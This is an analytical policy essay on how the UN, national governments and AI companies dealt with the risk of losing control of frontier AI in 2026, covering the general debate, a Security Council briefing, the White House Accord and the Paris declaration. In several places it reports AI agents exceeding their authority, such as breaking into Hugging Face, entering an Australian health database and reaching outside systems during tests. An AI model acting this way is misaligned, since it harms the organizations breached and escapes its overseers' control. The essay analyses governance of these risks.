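It is odd to ask companies for mandatory testing, since they can promise to test their models but only governments can require it. The signatories could have addressed that demand to themselves. They were more cautious about the new institution, which they asked UN members only to "explore". They also wrote that better oversight should not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. Kenya and South Africa would probably have found the call harder to sign without that line.

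Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had joined the call when Finland announced it, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Two were from Finland, whose president and prime minister both signed. For 17 of the countries, a president or prime minister signed, while the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed for theirs. Eleven of the 20 countries are in Europe. Kenya and South Africa were the only African signatories, and no Latin American government signed.

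Later reports give higher numbers, and the call was open for further signatures. On 22 September, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission. Two days later, the Future of Life Institute reported 22 countries, which could reflect another signature or a confusion between leaders and countries.

The countries that had not signed matter more than the exact number that had. On 22 September, Stanciuc listed the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among them. Nearly all the companies that build the most capable models are based in the United States and China, which makes those two countries "critical" states in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense. Twenty countries are also only about a tenth of the UN's members, well short of the third that Finnemore and Sikkink give as the tipping point.

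Some of the signatories have leverage. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and the United Arab Emirates is building very large AI data centers. But the call mentions neither chips nor data centers.

### What leaders told the Assembly

António Guterres opened the general debate on 22 September with his farewell address as Secretary-General. He asked governments to "advance the conditions for the responsible pacing of AI", as Borenstein (2026) reported in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*. He wanted conditions in which developers could slow down, but did not yet ask them to do so. He also proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, and urged the countries that lead in AI to talk to each other more. China Daily quoted him as saying, "The danger is technology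 without accountability."

Guterres drew more notice for saying that "killer robots must have no place in our future" than for his more unusual request about pacing. Autonomous weapons are a different problem from systems that escape their developers' control, because a country can ban a weapon that it fully controls, and a developer can lose control of a system that nobody designed as a weapon.

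President Trump spoke less than an hour later. He rejected a "globalist scheme" to control AI and announced that his government would now call the technology "super intelligence". "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he told the Assembly, though he added that the United States would watch it closely and try to lead safely. He granted that every major technology brings challenges, but compared people who warn about AI with those who, he claimed, had said that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. Borenstein traced this claim to a 2018 UN climate report, which estimated that the world would pass an agreed temperature limit in about 12 years but did not predict that everyone would die.

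Guterres had made that comparison easier a few days earlier by naming runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as "three existential threats", according to the Center on International Cooperation. Climate change is a familiar way for many delegations to explain how a danger can cross borders. But the comparison gives leaders who think scientists exaggerated the climate threat a reason to dismiss the warning about AI too.

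Stubb, one of the two leaders behind the call for control, told the Assembly that people "can and should be in the driver's seat". He saw three options: compete, cooperate or slow down. He chose cooperation and did not ask for slower development.

Emmanuel Macron of France wanted every region to have its own computing power, language models and ability to inspect the systems it uses. "We must build the capacity to audit these models," he said, so that governments would not have to rely on a few private companies. He acknowledged that a global race to build frontier models was under way and said France intended to take part. He was asking for more scrutiny of frontier AI and for more countries to build it. Independent auditors would help with both aims, but a wider race would give governments more developers to watch. Macron also called for cooperation on AI in space, defense and cybersecurity,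 and for action to protect children.

Several leaders from other regions were more concerned about who owns AI. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil accused a handful of technology companies of promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" while bypassing the UN and its Scientific Panel. He told the Assembly that failing to regulate them would be "an unforgivable historical omission". In China Daily's account, Lula was one of the few leaders to name the panel. He wanted firmer regulation than some of the call's signatories, but Brazil did not sign it. Lee Jae Myung of South Korea, which also did not sign, mainly discussed how to spread AI's benefits.

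Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine warned that AI might soon begin to decide what happens on the battlefield, and said "we need peace before we reach that point" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). The Assembly's work on civilian AI excludes the military uses he described.

British prime minister Andy Burnham made his main announcement at a meeting of business leaders during the week. He wanted "a single set of global principles and standards" for AI, and said it would be the main focus of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies.

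### The Security Council briefing

On 23 September France, which held the Security Council presidency that month, convened a ministerial briefing on AI and international security. The Council had discussed AI before, but this was its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control. France had to explain why the subject fell within the Council's mandate for international peace and security. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical expertise that has both peaceful and harmful uses. That argument justifies the Council's involvement in misuse better than in loss of control, because a system that escapes its developers' control is a matter for the Council only if it threatens peace between states.

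Yoshua Bengio spoke first, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clement Delangue of Hugging Face. Xinhua gives the fullest account of their requests, and Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, adds Bengio's call for licensing:

| Speaker | Main requests | On AI incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Licenses for frontier AI; international agreements that promote AI designed to be safe | A common definition and a shared reporting system |
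| Altman | Common standards for measuring what models can do and how risky they are | Fast, accurate reporting and classification; secure channels for sharing vulnerabilities and threats |
| Amodei | A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; ways for states to verify what models can do; common tests for misuse and loss of control | A notification system for incidents that matter to global security |
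| Delangue | More use of open-source AI, to spread capability and control more widely | Compulsory sharing of full "agent traces", the step-by-step records of what an agent did |

All four wanted governments to share information about incidents. The Assembly had left this out of the Global Dialogue's terms a year earlier. Sharing this information requires fairly little sacrifice, because a country can report an accident without giving up a model, a chip or a market.

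Their other requests reflect their positions. Common standards would place some burden on OpenAI and Anthropic, but large companies can usually meet them more easily than small ones. Delangue runs a business that hosts open models, so wider use of open-source AI would help it. Bengio has no frontier model to sell, and the licensing he requested would restrict the companies most, since a government could refuse a license.

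Bengio also tried to answer two common objections. He acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings of being a marketing stunt, and replied that independent experts had confirmed what the agents did that summer. "They took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human," he told the Council. He then rejected the companies' argument that competition prevents them from slowing down:

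> "The race is not a law of nature. It is the product of choices."

He added that the companies had said they would slow down if they could, and that "they can". He is right that any company can slow its own work, but it cannot slow the others. An international agreement is supposed to solve that problem, so this argument supports regulation better than it supports relying on restraint.

Altman and Amodei spoke more bluntly than executives usually do about their own products. Altman told the Council, "We could lose control of the future to AI," and Amodei said poorly managed AI was "a risk to humanity as a whole". OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had reported four recent cases in which its models reached other organizations' real systems during tests.

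Altman told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. This test may be harder to meet than he intended, because the Scientific Panel had told governments in July that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. A regulator who applied it strictly might already forbid some of the systems that leading companies want to build. Altman also argued that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026) and that elected governments should shape them.

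### How Council members replied

French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired, compared today's AI to the runaway computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* and to the start of the atomic age. He wanted states to regulate AI "just as with the atom". But states were slow to regulate nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957, 12 years after Hiroshima, and governments began signing the non-proliferation treaty in 1968.

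Barrot also said that AI's capabilities should develop no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. If France applied this rule to its own companies, it would have to be willing to slow them down, though Macron had told the Assembly the day before that France would join the race.

Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, treated the executives' testimony as a reason to act. He said they were telling governments "in stark terms" that companies could not prevent disaster alone, and that "we cannot ignore them because they are right". He asked for more transparency from AI companies and better preparation for accidents.

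White House science adviser Michael Kratsios drew the opposite conclusion from the same testimony, telling the Council that worries about control were "not a reason to pause" development or to create new global governance. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that he instead offered to share the technology's benefits with allies and partners. The Center on International Cooperation quotes him warning more broadly in the same speech that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". On that view, even a meeting with no decision-making power could be a problem if it led to more meetings.

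China's ambassador, Fu Cong, argued for weighing development and security equally. Much of ABC News's account of the speech concerns access and rivalry. Fu wanted countries to choose their AI technology freely, warned against a technology "clique" that forced others to take sides, criticized unnamed powers for seeking "digital hegemony" and promoted open-source models. Open-source models would appeal to the many governments that want affordable AI, but they are harder to reconcile with strict control of the most capable systems, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

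Russia's representative agreed that human control was the first requirement for reducing the risks. But he said each state should decide on those controls for itself, and that international talks must be between governments and proceed by consensus. Under those conditions, any government could block an agreement, and scientists, companies and campaigners would have no formal role in reaching one.

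Among the elected members, Liberia's ambassador, Lewis G. Brown II, made one of the clearest appeals for urgency. He warned that today's hesitation could become "tomorrow's catastrophe". Liberia's representatives may find it easier to speak plainly because the country has no frontier AI company and little influence over one.

The meeting was a briefing, and the Council does not appear to have adopted a resolution or statement. Any of the five permanent members could have vetoed a binding decision. France and Britain wanted common international rules, but the United States and Russia objected to international control.

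### "We need more"

The Future of Life Institute responded twice in the same week. On 24 September its president, Anthony Aguirre, called the appeals for pacing and cooperation "welcome" but complained that the situation required "practical solutions". Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, asked every country to do four things:

- license AI systems both before companies develop them and before they release them, with proof that they are safe and controllable
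- make companies liable for harm, and executives criminally liable if it is significant
- halt the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that repeatedly improves itself
- shut companies that fail basic safety requirements out of the national market

Four days later, the institute's policy director replied to the Norwegian-Finnish call in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026). Brakel called the new institution and the companies' offers to accept on-site inspectors "excellent first steps, but we need more". He feared that governments might combine inspections with a "liability shield", protecting companies from lawsuits in return for their cooperation. A company that caused serious harm could then point to its inspection certificate. He also wanted countries to invest in hardware that could verify compliance with a future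 agreement. He noted that the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had already urged governments to press companies for immediate limits on self-improving AI.

The complaint is fair about the call's wording. The call's signatories set no date, named no capability threshold and proposed no penalty. They asked for an institution that could "enable verification" but did not say what inspectors would check or how. Investing in verification hardware would fill part of this gap, and the signatories could start doing so without permission from the United States or China.

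Aguirre's list has its own practical problems. A government can license development only where it has jurisdiction, and most signatories have no frontier developer to license. Any country could legally exclude a company from its market, but a small country that excluded OpenAI would hurt its own users much more than the company. The threat becomes credible if it comes from a large market. The European Commission and eight EU governments had signed the call, but they had given no sign of planning anything like this.

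Brakel exaggerated in announcing that heads of state had recognized "for the first time" that companies cannot manage AI's risks alone, since governments had accepted much the same point in the Bletchley Declaration. The newer elements in 2026 were the proposed institution and its capability thresholds.

### Promises in Washington and Paris

On 29 September, a week after rejecting international control, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments with AI companies. The same day, he issued an executive order directing federal agencies to use his new name for AI without changing its legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

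The Accord got its first deadlines in December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. An auditor chosen and paid by the company is a weaker check than the independent evaluator intended in the Norwegian-Finnish call. It is unclear what would happen to a company that missed the deadline.

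Even so, the Accord comes closer to the outside evaluation demanded in the call than anything the Assembly has agreed. It covers the American companies that matter most, and it came from a government that had refused to discuss global governance. There is little reason to credit the UN, because officials and companies must have worked on the text before the high-level week, and employees' warnings and the summer's incidents had already alarmed Congress.

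The United States and China also dealt with each other directly. President Xi Jinping arrived in Washington for a state visit on the day of the Council briefing. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that the two governments had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Borenstein and Peltz. The Center on International Cooperation later described the result as a narrow deal on incidents. Their agreement, despite opposing positions in the Security Council, suggests that incident reporting is the easiest place to start.

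France brought governments and companies together in Paris on 9 November. Stubb joined by video, as Teige (2026) reported in *Finland's AI Safety Push*. The resulting declaration cites both the Council briefing and the Norwegian-Finnish call, so its drafters at least wanted to present it as a continuation of September. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the original signatories:

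| Group | Signatories on 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Sakana AI, Synthesia, Domyn, Black Forest Labs |
| Civil society | AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero, SaferAI |

The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They named dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". None of the Assembly's main texts on AI mentions loss of control. The signatories also agreed to publish their evaluation findings in a standard format, leaving out sensitive material, and to create a public collection of results. This could help a country with no testing laboratory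 of its own compare several models without relying on a single company's report. Teige reports that the signatories also pledged to share warnings about serious incidents.

The main weakness is in the pledge to comply with "rigorous safety standards". The signatories meant standards that competent national authorities have "established or recognized", under those authorities' oversight. The pledge would therefore place a real obligation on a company in a country with strict standards, but it requires very little of a company whose national authority has set none. What it requires of OpenAI and Anthropic in practice may depend partly on the standards due in January under the White House Accord.

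OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies in both groups. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX accepted the American deadlines but were not among the original Paris signatories. No Chinese company or government had signed in Paris either, though the declaration was still open.

The Assembly's First Committee approved the text on autonomous weapons in October, and its Second Committee approved the Russian draft in November. Neither text deals with frontier AI escaping its developers' control. The countries behind the September call could have asked for an "additional" agenda item on the new institution, but none seems to have done so.

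### Attention, understanding and priority

Rahman had figures to support his remark that AI had moved to the center of the debate. Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026) reports that, by his count, 128 of the 194 delegations (66 percent) raised AI, compared with five four years earlier. More delegations discussed AI than climate change or human rights. This is very strong evidence of attention, although UN News did not explain the counting method.

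The rise was probably less sudden than it looks from the two figures. The 2022 debate took place two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so some of the increase must have come in the three sessions in between. The count also includes every kind of concern about AI. Rahman singled out one speaker's line, "No machine possesses democratic legitimacy", which applies at least as well to a computer that decides who gets welfare payments as to a frontier model that escapes its developers' control. Nobody appears to have counted the speeches that mentioned loss of control.

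Leaders' understanding is harder to judge from the short quotations reporters choose. Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, thought neither Guterres nor Trump had been useful. He told Borenstein that one had made the subject sound like science fiction and the other had treated it as no problem. He thought the interesting debate was about which mechanisms actually provide control. His criticism is a little unfair to Guterres, who had warned about killer robots but had also proposed a risk framework and independent oversight. But Hoffmann was right that much of the public argument was about whether to worry, and very little was about how to keep control.

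The best sign of understanding may have come from Australia. On the day of the Council briefing, prime minister Anthony Albanese disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation. He had signed the Norwegian-Finnish call two days earlier. A leader whose own officials have had to investigate such an incident has less need for analogies to films or the atom. But Albanese could have learned about the danger from the incident itself, without help from campaigners or the UN.

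Only five of the 20 countries that launched the September call were among the original Paris signatories seven weeks later: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Germany, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa were among the 15 missing. The missing countries may not have been invited, or may have wanted more time to study the more detailed Paris commitments. But the comparison suggests that signing a general statement during high-level week is a weak predictor of which countries will do the follow-up work. France was not among the September signatories, but it convened the Council and then the Paris meeting.

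Britain's G20 promise is another sign that the subject is a priority, because a presidency lasts only a year and each subject it chooses displaces another. The United States and China are both G20 members, so Burnham will host the critical states, though most UN members will be absent. Britain did not sign the September call or the Paris declaration, and it has not yet said what its single set of standards would require.

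Guterres, the UN official who has raised the subject most persistently, is also about to leave. His successor takes office on 1 January 2027 and will have other demands on their time. The 20 governments that asked UN members to explore a new institution can still bring a proposal to the Global Dialogue in New York in May, but have not yet published one.

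## What keeps advanced AI low on the agenda?

Two thirds of delegations raised AI in the 2026 general debate, but no government seems to have put a text on loss of control over AI before the Assembly. The AI drafts that committees approved that autumn dealt with weapons, development and the UN's own role. Some of the reasons are gaps in knowledge or staff, which campaigners could help to fill. Others are differences of interest, which can remain even when a government understands the danger.

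### American opposition

The United States led the Assembly's first resolution on AI in March 2024. Eighteen months later, under a new administration, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to control AI centrally, as Klare reported. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the United States as alone in pushing back. The country stayed away from the launch of the Global Dialogue the day after Kratsios spoke, though Microsoft and Meta took part.

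This broke with President Trump's own earlier policy as well as President Biden's. In Trump's first term, the United States endorsed AI principles at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and helped found the Global Partnership on AI. The US position could therefore change again, even if the same party stays in power.

The Assembly created the Scientific Panel in August 2025 without a vote, but in February 2026 the American delegate insisted on a recorded vote on appointing its 40 members. She called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against.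 America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, The Republic reported. Ukraine abstained because it objected to the panel's Russian expert.

Only 121 members took a position, so 72 recorded no vote. In the Second Committee's vote on AI that November, 10 or 15 members recorded no vote, depending on which press count is right. Some of the 72 had probably expected an appointment without a vote and sent nobody. Others may not have wanted to oppose Washington in public.

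The United States has also voted against several other texts on AI and related technology. In November 2025, only Argentina joined it in voting against a draft that the United Nations lists under information technology for sustainable development, according to a UN voting record. The two votes on military AI below come from the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

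| Date | Subject | For / against / abstaining | Who joined the US in voting no |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Information technology for development (Second Committee) | 2 against, 1 abstaining | Argentina |
| December 2025 | AI in nuclear command systems | 118 / 9 / 44 | Argentina, Britain, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia |
| December 2025 | AI in the military domain | 167 / 5 / 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia |
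| February 2026 | Members of the Scientific Panel | 117 / 2 / 2 | Paraguay |
| November 2026 | Russian draft on AI governance (Second Committee) | 79 / 57 / 47 | Much of the West, including Japan, Norway and Switzerland |

A government may vote against a text for reasons other than its substance. Britain, France and the United States opposed the text on nuclear command, which demanded human control, although all three had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States complained that the Russian draft favored particular technologies, and Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural, according to EconoTimes. The United States also votes against many texts unrelated to AI. At the same meeting, it opposed a draft on sand and dust storms because it referred to meetings in Tehran.

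American officials justify their position on AI mainly by citing innovation, sovereignty and competition with China. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration complained that international efforts often lead to "burdensome regulations" and are increasingly open to Chinese influence. CSIS explains that the administration would rather set standards by exporting American technology until most of the world uses it. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, urged governments to see AI "through the lens of opportunity", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He offered partner countries "innovation sovereignty", which means contributing to future breakthroughs without trying to own every part of the supply chain.

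There are good arguments for the American position. The best models change several times a year, so a treaty that took four years to negotiate might regulate technology no longer in use. Most governments at the Assembly have no frontier company, so they would be voting to place burdens on others. Inspectors have no reliable way to detect a secret training program in a rival country. American officials could reasonably fear that a treaty would bind American companies more tightly than Chinese ones, because employees and journalists in the United States expose violations.

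These are arguments against binding global rules, which the Assembly has no power to impose. They are much weaker against a panel of scientists that cannot even make recommendations. Kratsios answers that dialogue can drift toward governance, which is a fair description of how the climate treaty came about. But if the United States stays out of the discussion, it gives up its best chance to influence the outcome.

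Washington has not applied the policy strictly. *国际会议时间变了* (2026), the Chinese news site Guancha's summary of a Christian Science Monitor report, describes a new working group at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, on standards for trustworthy AI agents. An official there said the American government had approved the group's creation but had not joined it.

The American opposition rests partly on a belief about the risk. In September 2025 Kratsios dismissed existential risk as an "ideological fixation", along with social equity and climate "catastrophism". A year later he told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause, which allows that the worries may be reasonable. Better evidence might shift his view of the risk further, but it would not make Washington any more willing to give China a say over American companies.

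### China's two messages

Chinese diplomats support most of what the United States opposes at the UN, though seldom because they worry about losing control of AI. At the Council's 2025 debate, vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu attacked "artificially imposed technological barriers", by which he meant American export controls. In February 2026 China's delegate urged the Scientific Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", the United Nations reported. Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026) reports that ambassador Jia Guide told the Global Dialogue in July that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and that countries had a right to choose AI products without pressure to take sides. China again called for UN-centered rules and more open-source cooperation with developing countries in the Xiong'an Vision, a policy document released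 in October, according to Mills's *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (2026).

China also wants its own organization. In July 2025 premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. It could give poorer countries training and technology faster than the UN can. It could also let China set the agenda in a way it cannot among the UN's 193 members. The proposal is in tension with China's insistence on the UN as the main channel for AI governance.

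China's official and semi-official writing at home expresses more alarm about AI than its diplomacy does. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, was led jointly by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, and its contributors included staff of Alibaba, Tencent and the AI company MiniMax. It has a section on preventing major global risks and describes existing Chinese guidelines as a response to "technological loss of control". In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk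 to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

Chinese leaders seem to know about the dangers of advanced AI. Their diplomats probably stress access to AI at the General Assembly because most members want it. They also have a reasonable argument that a country without computers or engineers can neither benefit from AI nor check whether it is safe.

CSIS offers a less generous explanation, that the Chinese Communist Party uses the UN to weaken American leadership and win support. American absence helps it do so, because diplomats tend to listen to the people who turn up. Guancha reports that the United States sent only an assistant secretary from the Commerce Department to the opening of the July meetings in Geneva, with a White House official speaking a day later, while Chinese officials attended many events. Linda Bonyo, who founded a Kenyan legal organization, said that she and her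 colleagues used to hold online meetings in the East African afternoon so that Americans could join, but now hold them in the morning, which suits China. This is a small anecdote, and Guancha had an obvious reason to repeat it.

Neither explanation shows how far China would go to prevent loss of control. An essay in a party journal is not binding. China has not publicly offered concessions such as letting foreign experts test a Chinese company's best model before its release, or agreeing not to publish the most dangerous models openly.

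### What developing countries want first

When the Assembly voted on the Scientific Panel's members, Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, talked about a fair part in AI governance and about better public services, education and health. Iran asked that developing countries receive impartial scientific guidance. In the November debate on the Russian draft, Cuba wanted them to have a real role in making the technology and its rules. Even António Guterres, who has warned about AI for nine years, put access first when he opened the Dialogue in Geneva. *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (张, 2026) reports that he asked for greater access for the billions of people whom the technology has left out. His remarks on safety put children first.

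These priorities are easy to understand. The International Telecommunication Union estimates that about 2.2 billion people were still offline in 2025, and researchers at Oxford found specialized AI data centers in only 32 countries. A minister whose schools have no internet has an urgent problem with a known solution, while loss of control over AI is an uncertain risk that the minister can do very little about.

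*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the AI rules of 20 economies, counting the European Union as one, that host no frontier developer. Each has to govern models built abroad "by companies it cannot license or tax". Only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU had a binding rule requiring model developers to evaluate their systems. The study covers only risk, and Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues acknowledge that for many governments a fair share of the benefits is "the more pressing half" of AI policy. They also discuss the analyst Anton Leicht's view that such countries should give up on constraining frontier developers and concentrate on how people use AI within their borders.

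Suspicion of rich countries' motives also keeps advanced AI low on the agenda. Delegates remember the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which let five countries keep their weapons while the other members agreed not to acquire any. A licensing system for frontier AI could similarly protect today's leading companies from new competitors, so governments such as Nigeria's or Indonesia's have good reason to ask who would get the licenses.

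But a country that has no AI company can still suffer when another country's company loses control of a system, and it will usually have fewer engineers to repair the damage. Similarly, small island states produced almost none of the emissions that cause climate change, yet from 1990 they negotiated as a bloc and became some of the most persistent advocates of emissions limits. Liberia's speech to the Security Council in September 2026 suggests that some African governments could take the same view of AI. Schwab and colleagues also found that Kenya and Nigeria were drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in their sample.

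The Group of 77 is less united than its joint statements suggest. It has 134 members, but only 79 countries in total voted for the Russian draft, which promised developing countries wider access. At least 55 members of the group therefore voted no, abstained or stayed away.

Campaigners will probably fail to persuade these governments that access matters less than catastrophe. A more promising approach would follow the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, whose fourth article promised help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up the bomb. A similar bargain on AI might offer computing power and training in return for support for safety rules. The line about access in the Norwegian-Finnish call was a small gesture in this direction, but the signatories offered no money.

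### Doubts about the warning itself

The computer scientist Henry Hoffmann told Borenstein of the Associated Press that treating AI as either science fiction or a non-issue makes people "pick a team". He thought there should be no "sides" on whether powerful autonomous systems need adequate control. But people do take sides, partly because they have reasonable doubts about who is giving the warning and what exactly it is about.

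**The suspicion that companies' warnings about AI are marketing** goes back several years. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a program that wrote passable paragraphs, because people might misuse it. The company released it nine months later and reported no strong evidence of misuse. In October 2023, Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's main AI research team, argued that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction to get rules that would burden their open-source competitors. Investors may also take a warning that a product could end the world as a sign that the product is powerful and therefore valuable.

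The companies' lobbying has given critics more material. In May 2023 Sam Altman told US senators that the government should license the most powerful models. Two years later he told them that requiring official approval before release would be "disastrous". A diplomat who compares those statements might reasonably conclude that Altman's warnings don't reliably indicate which rules his company will accept.

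However, a warning can be good for business and still be true. Tobacco and oil companies spent decades playing down the dangers of their products, so an industry that advertises its own danger is at least unusual. Some of the evidence now comes from people with nothing to sell, such as the researchers at METR who investigated the breach of Hugging Face. A leader who distrusts Altman can ignore him and still read the Scientific Panel's brief. The marketing objection is a good reason to ask for independent evidence and to be careful about inviting chief executives as the main messengers, but it has very little bearing on how large the risk is.

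**The lack of a definition** is a more practical problem. President Trump has renamed all AI "super intelligence", though the leaders who spoke after him still said "artificial intelligence". Rahman's closing speech to the general debate was about AI of every kind, but Xinhua described its subject as "AI, or artificial general intelligence". Readers of that report could think 128 delegations had discussed AGI. National laws are not much clearer. Schwab and colleagues found that three quarters of the binding instruments in their sample do not define general-purpose AI, and that definitions appear mostly in strategy papers and guidance, where they have the least legal effect.

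Skeptics are right that nobody can enforce a ban on something undefined, but lawmakers can define something narrower. California's law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. This threshold is crude, because a cleverly trained smaller model could be more dangerous, but regulators can measure computing operations. The Assembly has also acted without an agreed definition before. A committee that dates from 1996 has never agreed on a general definition of terrorism, yet the Assembly adopted treaties on terrorist bombings in 1997, terrorist financing in 1999 and nuclear terrorism in 2005. Governments could similarly leave AGI undefined and still agree on how to report incidents in which an AI agent evades its operators.

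Some critics argue that talk of extinction **distracts from the people AI is already harming**. A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* made this case, asking people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI posed risks in the present. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi found no such effect on ordinary readers, but they tested readers' concern, not how diplomats divide limited meeting time. The Global Dialogue lasts two days, so an hour spent on runaway agents leaves an hour less for biased welfare software.

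The General Assembly's main AI resolutions cover present harms but not loss of control, so present harms have so far crowded out advanced AI risks, rather than the reverse. Governments could worry that discussing advanced AI would later distract from present harms, but that worry does not explain what they have already agreed.

The UN's own language about AI may discourage debate more than any of these objections. Natorski finds that multilateral texts tend to present AI as inevitable and as the start of a new era. The Pact for the Future, for example, describes digital technologies as already "dramatically changing our world". If delegates believe that AI will arrive at its own pace whatever they do, they will naturally discuss how to adapt to it and share it, and are less likely to ask whether companies should build certain systems at all.

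### A short-staffed organization with a crowded agenda

Before the 2026 debate began, the political risk analyst Ian Bremmer said that dealing with AI might be one of the most meaningful roles the UN could have, but that the UN's power was limited. The UN is also short of money. The Assembly approved a regular budget of $3.45 billion for 2026, about 7 percent less than for 2025, and Guterres had proposed cutting almost one post in five. Members ended 2025 owing a record $1.57 billion, and in January 2026 Guterres warned them of "imminent financial collapse". The United States, which is supposed to pay 22 percent of the regular budget, owed the most.

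The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the Scientific Panel and the Dialogue within existing resources, which then shrank. This leaves both bodies more dependent on voluntary donors, whose influence critics already distrust. But lack of money probably harms follow-up work more than it harms awareness. The panel produced two publications in its first year on a small budget, and more money could not have made governments read them.

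**Small missions** face a tighter limit. A mission with five diplomats cannot put one person on each of the six Main Committees, let alone spare someone to study frontier AI. The First Committee alone handled 63 drafts in 2025, with 160 requests for votes on drafts or parts of them. Diana Panke's *Unequal Actors in Equalising Institutions* (2013) found that states with few staff take less part in the Assembly's negotiations, and that their diplomats often receive no instructions from home. When Zambia recently abstained on the Russian draft, its delegate cited the lack of secured resources for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the second Global Dialogue.

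Some countries also risk losing their vote. Under Article 19 of the Charter, a member that owes two years' contributions cannot vote in the Assembly. On the day the Assembly voted on the Scientific Panel, the Secretary-General told members that Ghana, Togo and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had just paid enough to bring their debts below that amount.

Campaigners could address this obstacle more easily than any of the others. A travel grant for two officials from Zambia's technology ministry, or a shared technical adviser for ten small missions, would cost very little compared with a publicity campaign. Those governments would need to trust the adviser, which rules out most companies and probably some campaign groups.

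**Wars** compete with AI for decision-makers' time. When Rahman summed up the 2026 debate, he said that "one word came before all others", and it was peace. A foreign minister who has 20 minutes with a counterpart in New York will usually spend them on a war, a hostage or a trade dispute. But 128 delegations still mentioned AI that year, so wars have not kept it out of speeches. They are more likely to keep it out of the private meetings where leaders make deals.

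**The search for consensus** lets a determined minority remove whatever it dislikes. CSIS calls the text that created the Dialogue a "minimum common denominator". If each of the 193 members independently had only a 1 percent chance of objecting to a particular sentence, the chance that nobody objected would be 0.99<sup>193</sup>, or about 14 percent. Governments tend to object in blocs, which makes agreement more likely than this, but several members would be far more than 1 percent likely to object to a sentence about slowing down AI.

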